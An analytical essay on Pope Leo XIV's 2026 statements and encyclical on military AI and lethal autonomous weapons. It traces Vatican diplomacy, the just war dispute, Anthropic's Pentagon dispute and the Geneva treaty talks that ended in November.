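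But approval can become a formality when a machine produces targets faster than anyone can check them. One of Abraham's officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and was merely "a stamp of approval". Several said the check often consisted of confirming that the target was male. On 21 October 2025, the Holy See Mission described a similar danger in nuclear command, arguing that AI and other new technologies "shorten decision-making windows" and reduce human oversight.

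Abraham's witnesses were anonymous officers describing one army, so their accounts cannot show how common this is. Long before AI existed, commanders also approved target lists they had barely read. But a commander cannot question software or punish it for carelessness, as he can the staff officer who drew up a list. The witnesses' accounts do show that a rule requiring human approval does not guarantee a human decision. A rule would also have to specify how much time and information the person needs.

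Leo is broadly right that militaries are delegating more to AI, although they delegate finding targets more than the final decision to attack. There is much weaker evidence that leaders delegate to avoid blame. Ukraine wants drones that survive jamming, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". These are military motives, whatever effect delegation has on responsibility, and they fit the Italian text of the message better than the English one.

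Leo's claim about private interests is harder to assess. Companies stand to gain from military AI, and Holland & Knight wrote its summary of the Pentagon memoranda for contractors who want that business. Yet in the best-known American dispute of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

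A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not promise to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but not that it has put Claude in one. It also shows a state pressing a company to drop its limits, which is nearly the opposite of what Leo describes. This one case does not refute him, since other suppliers accepted the government's terms.

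### How the press reported the passage

News agencies gave the AI passage different prominence. Agence France-Presse led with it and quoted the phrase "destructive betrayal" in the first sentence (GMA News' *Pope Leo warns over use of AI in the military*). The Star's *Pope Leo decries leaders who invoke religion for violence and nationalism* (2025) put religion first and AI second. The Associated Press led with deterrence and gave AI a single sentence, which merged two of Leo's arguments. According to its story, carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, private interests push countries towards AI-powered military advances that fuel the "irrationality" of deterrence, but Leo did not connect that word with AI.

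Catholic outlets used the Italian image of a spiral in English. Rome Reports' *Pope Leo condemns blasphemy in first annual message for peace* (2026) quoted Leo on the "de-responsibility" of leaders and an "unprecedented destructive spiral", a nearly literal translation. The headline of Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV warns against destructive spiral of autonomous weapons and escalation* (2025) also uses "spiral", but the article quotes "betrayal" from the official English translation. The story began in Spanish at the news agency ACI Prensa, which probably explains the mixed wording. Its editors also added the term "autonomous weapons", which Leo had not used.

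## From the message to the encyclical and the Geneva talks, 2026

Leo's peace message contained almost no proposals that a government could accept or refuse, but his diplomats made one within weeks. In February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho, who handles multilateral affairs at the Vatican's Secretariat of State, spoke at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum in Geneva where the nuclear powers and scores of other states are supposed to negotiate arms treaties. He asked states for an immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, as Crux (2026) reported. He argued that when such weapons become the combatants, human moral judgement disappears, "as does the burden of responsibility", and war becomes easier to start.

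Pacho also told the delegates that stalemate had deprived their conference of its reason to exist, so by his own account it could not act on his request. According to Watkins (2026) in *Holy See*, he also warned against putting weapons in outer space.

On 1 May the Holy See (2026) quoted the peace message at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York. It used the lines in which Leo regrets that people could see it as a fault "not to react to attacks" to argue that security built on fear cannot last. It then asked every state to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

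The diplomats treated the peace message mainly as a text about deterrence. They discussed AI in the same speech but did not quote Leo on it. They said that AI in nuclear systems shortens the time people have to decide in a crisis, and that handing decisions about nuclear weapons to automated systems "raises profound ethical and security concerns".

### Weapons and AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. He spoke at its presentation on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended.

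The encyclical covers AI in general, and four paragraphs (nos. 197 to 200) deal with weapons. Leo's central rule is in no. 198: "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems." He argues that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". Tomasi had argued much the same in Geneva in 2014. Leo also warns that AI will accustom people to the idea that violence is inevitable "and needs only to be optimized".

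He then sets three criteria for the use of AI in war. A person must bear responsibility for the decision, that person must have time to make a moral judgement, and the decision must protect civilians. He also sets three practical requirements. Others must be able to trace how a decision came about, humans must keep control, and states must agree on an international framework.

An invented case shows how these work together. An officer is watching a road near the front. Her software combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and identifies a lorry as a rocket launcher with 90 percent probability. The lorry is passing a market and will reach a tunnel in two minutes.

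Under no. 198 the software may find the lorry and show it to her, but it may not fire, even with a score of 99 percent. If she orders the strike, she must be able to answer for it as her own decision, so "the system recommended it" is no defence. Two minutes may be enough for her to study the video and ask for a second source. If she has only ten seconds, she cannot make a moral judgement, and the criterion implies that she should let the lorry go. She also has to consider the market, and perhaps wait until the lorry has passed it.

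The requirements concern the system around her. Her army must record the sensor data, the score, what she saw and how long she looked, so that an investigator can tell a software fault from her own carelessness. She must actually be able to refuse, and to call off the missile if a bus pulls up beside the lorry. The international framework matters because the other side should follow the same rules. If it doesn't, the lorry she spares may be used to shell a town that evening, and Leo's rule then leads to deaths, as Tomasi's did.

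These criteria require more than a human in the loop. The Israeli officer who told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target approved every one, but he would fail the time criterion and probably the responsibility criterion. Leo's requirements therefore also apply to software that only recommends targets.

They also leave hard cases open. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile destroys only a machine, so it is probably acceptable. If the same gun fires at a crewed aircraft, it is making a lethal decision, yet the ship's crew may have no more time to respond than they would with a missile. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), distinguishes drones that a human operator controls remotely from weapons that search for targets using a programmed profile. This distinction helps with clear cases, but less with Ukraine's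 drones, which combine human and automatic control.

### How the encyclical compares with the message

On AI in war, the encyclical is better than the peace message in nearly every respect. Leo only complained in December, but in May he gave a prohibition, reasons for it, and tests that a military lawyer could start to work with. The tests are principles, and armies would still have to decide how many minutes a judgement takes. The encyclical also carries more doctrinal weight.

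In nos. 197 to 200, Leo cites the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* and not his own peace message, so the citations do not support reading the message as a first draft of these paragraphs. The choice makes sense, because *Antiqua et Nova* covers autonomous weapons more fully.

*The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, from the Arms Control Association, also traces the encyclical to a longer history. For more than a decade the Church has brought AI industry and religious leaders together in the Minerva Dialogues, and in July 2025 Nobel laureates and Catholic experts met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The message and the encyclical share a concern with responsibility, but the encyclical would probably be much the same if Leo had never written the message.

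### The dispute over just war theory

Leo started a separate argument with one sentence in no. 192. He writes that just war theory is "now outdated" and complains that people have too often used it to defend wars of every sort. The sentence makes an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". His reason is that humanity now has better tools for resolving conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.

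Agence France-Presse linked the sentence to Leo's clash with the White House over the war with Iran, in a story Gulf Today published as *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). If Leo was objecting to abuse of the theory, his critics have a fair reply. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative American opinion site, argued that the tradition coming from Augustine was meant "to make war harder, not easier, to justify". A government that abuses the theory has broken its strict conditions, which is a reason to enforce them. The appeal to Augustine must also have stung Leo, who calls himself Augustine's son.

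National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* compares no. 192 with no. 79 of *Gaudium et Spes*, in which the Second Vatican Council held that governments keep a right to legitimate defence after exhausting peaceful means, as long as the danger of war remains and no international authority is strong enough to prevent it. This is awkward for Leo because the council's reason, the lack of a powerful enough world authority, still applies in 2026, and diplomacy and forgiveness already existed in 1965.

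It is unclear how much of just war theory Leo meant to discard. Cardinal Czerny took the sentence literally. When he presented the encyclical in Sofia in November, he said that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). But anyone who keeps a right of self-defence has to say when a state may use it and how far it may go. The usual conditions are part of just war theory: force must be a last resort, must not do more harm than it prevents and must spare civilians. *Antiqua et Nova*, which Leo cites a few paragraphs later, relies on the condition of last resort. Leo's demand that AI-assisted decisions protect civilians belongs to the same tradition.

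The most sensible reading is that Leo rejects the theory as a justification for wars other than defensive ones but keeps most of its limits. That would rule out an attack to prevent a distant threat. It might also rule out sending troops to stop a massacre in another country, which older versions of the theory could allow. The people facing the massacre would have reason to object. Leo could have prevented much of the dispute by explaining in another sentence or two what "strictest" means.

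### Craig Albert's case for military AI

Craig Albert, a Catholic convert, directs the graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in the United States. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, published in July, Albert (2026) writes that he cannot treat an encyclical "as just another op-ed". He accepts Leo's account of human dignity but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that protecting that dignity requires democratic societies to be prepared to use AI responsibly in war, so they should keep developing military AI under much stronger guardrails. He also denies that just war theory is outdated.

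The arms race makes this argument persuasive. If authoritarian states build these systems and democracies do not, the democracies may lose wars, which would harm their citizens' dignity far more than a well-regulated targeting program would. Even if a pope asks all states to stop, defence ministers have to plan for those that will not.

Leo can answer part of this, because he and Albert disagree less than Albert's framing suggests. Albert takes him to hold that war itself is morally unacceptable, which gives too little weight to Leo's exception for self-defence. Leo also grants in no. 183 that AI can help to protect civilians, so he does not reject every military use, even though his warning in no. 198 that AI "can only bring about conflict more quickly" sounds that way on its own. An army could follow the encyclical and still use AI to detect incoming missiles, to warn a pilot that a building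 is a school, or to find the lorry in the example above.

They do disagree where speed decides the outcome. If an enemy's drones choose their own targets in a fraction of a second, an army that gives its officers time for moral judgement may be too slow to survive. Leo's remedy is the international framework, which would bind both sides. Until one exists, he is asking the more scrupulous army to accept a military disadvantage, and he does not say in nos. 197 to 200 how large it may be. This disadvantage is Albert's best point, and it is also a good argument for a treaty.

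In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026) argues that states should take Leo's call to "disarm" AI literally for autonomous weapons. Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training and a humanitarian worker, expects automated force to fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it, many of them in the Global South. Albert compares democracies with their rivals, but most countries are neither, and a race between great powers gives them new dangers without new protection.

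### Leo's appeal before the Geneva conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, were due to hold their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Their expert group had agreed on a final report on 4 September. The group's chair had secured consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The experts had agreed on what an instrument might contain, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

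Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. Løvold took the vote as a sign of broad support for controls.

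The next day, in an address at the Vatican, Leo said that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and encouraged the states meeting in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). The peace message had lacked an appeal like this, which specified a weapon, a meeting and an aim. Still, "steps toward" a ban is softer than the treaty and immediate moratorium that his diplomats wanted.

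He also returned to responsibility, saying that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some people propose, could leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". The peace message had described leaders who use machines to avoid responsibility, and legal personhood would make this easier.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had made a similar appeal in August. They warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", and called the November conference the clearest path to a binding treaty.

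### What the Holy See asked for in November

In a working paper submitted to the conference, the Holy See renewed the call for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, "with a clear and specific prohibition on those that target human beings". The prohibition would also cover weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Holy See also argued that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact in unforeseen ways and set off an uncontrollable escalation.

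InfoVaticana describes a two-stage plan, the moratorium followed by a binding treaty that bans these two classes of weapon and regulates the rest. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for AI and cited *Magnifica Humanitas* in support of halting the technological arms race. The Holy See prudently left out just war theory, although Czerny was discussing it in Bulgaria the same week, because a delegation can oppose autonomous weapons whatever it thinks about just war.

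In 2016 the Holy See wanted a general prohibition on autonomous weapons, but the new plan would permanently ban only some of them. This brings the Holy See close to Guterres and Spoljaric, who ask for "specific prohibitions and restrictions". But the clause on accidental casualties is still very broad. Almost any explosive weapon used near people can be expected to kill some of them by accident, so a strict reading would leave little to regulate except weapons used at sea, in deserts or against incoming missiles.

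### The mandate to "elaborate"

Most states at the conference wanted a treaty. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia were the main opponents. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

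In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the last night. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly favours a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. On Friday afternoon the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". The majority settled first for a "protocol", then for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then for one without that presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

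The parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is undecided. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work "should be conducted over the next two years", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story. That suggests the work will run until late 2028, but Schialer's deadline for a draft protocol was dropped.

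Reactions were divided. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch was disappointed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's assessment that the treaty talks had collapsed.

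The talks made some progress. The experts' last report dealt with elements of an instrument, and the parties have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. Thöni expects them to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may only regulate, roughly the division that the Holy See proposed. But the critics are closer to the truth, because Russia and the United States can each still block the text, keep it from being binding, or both, and neither has given any sign of wanting a treaty.

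States ended 2026 without agreeing on a moratorium or finishing a treaty, the two things the Holy See had asked for most often. Vatican diplomats had wanted the treaty finished by that year. Leo's appeal did not change the position of either of the governments that mattered most.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the Convention. They could then adopt one by majority, as campaigners have long wanted. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so it would not bind two of the armies that worry the Vatican most. But it might still make the weapons harder to defend in public, and a treaty negotiated inside the Convention, where both powers have a veto, may never bind them either.

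### The theme for January 2027

On 11 August, three months before the conference, the Vatican announced the theme of Leo's World Day of Peace message for 1 January 2027, "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace". The theme gives technology more prominence than the 2026 message did, where military AI took up four sentences. The Vatican released the 2026 message on 18 December 2025, so the new one will probably appear in mid-December.
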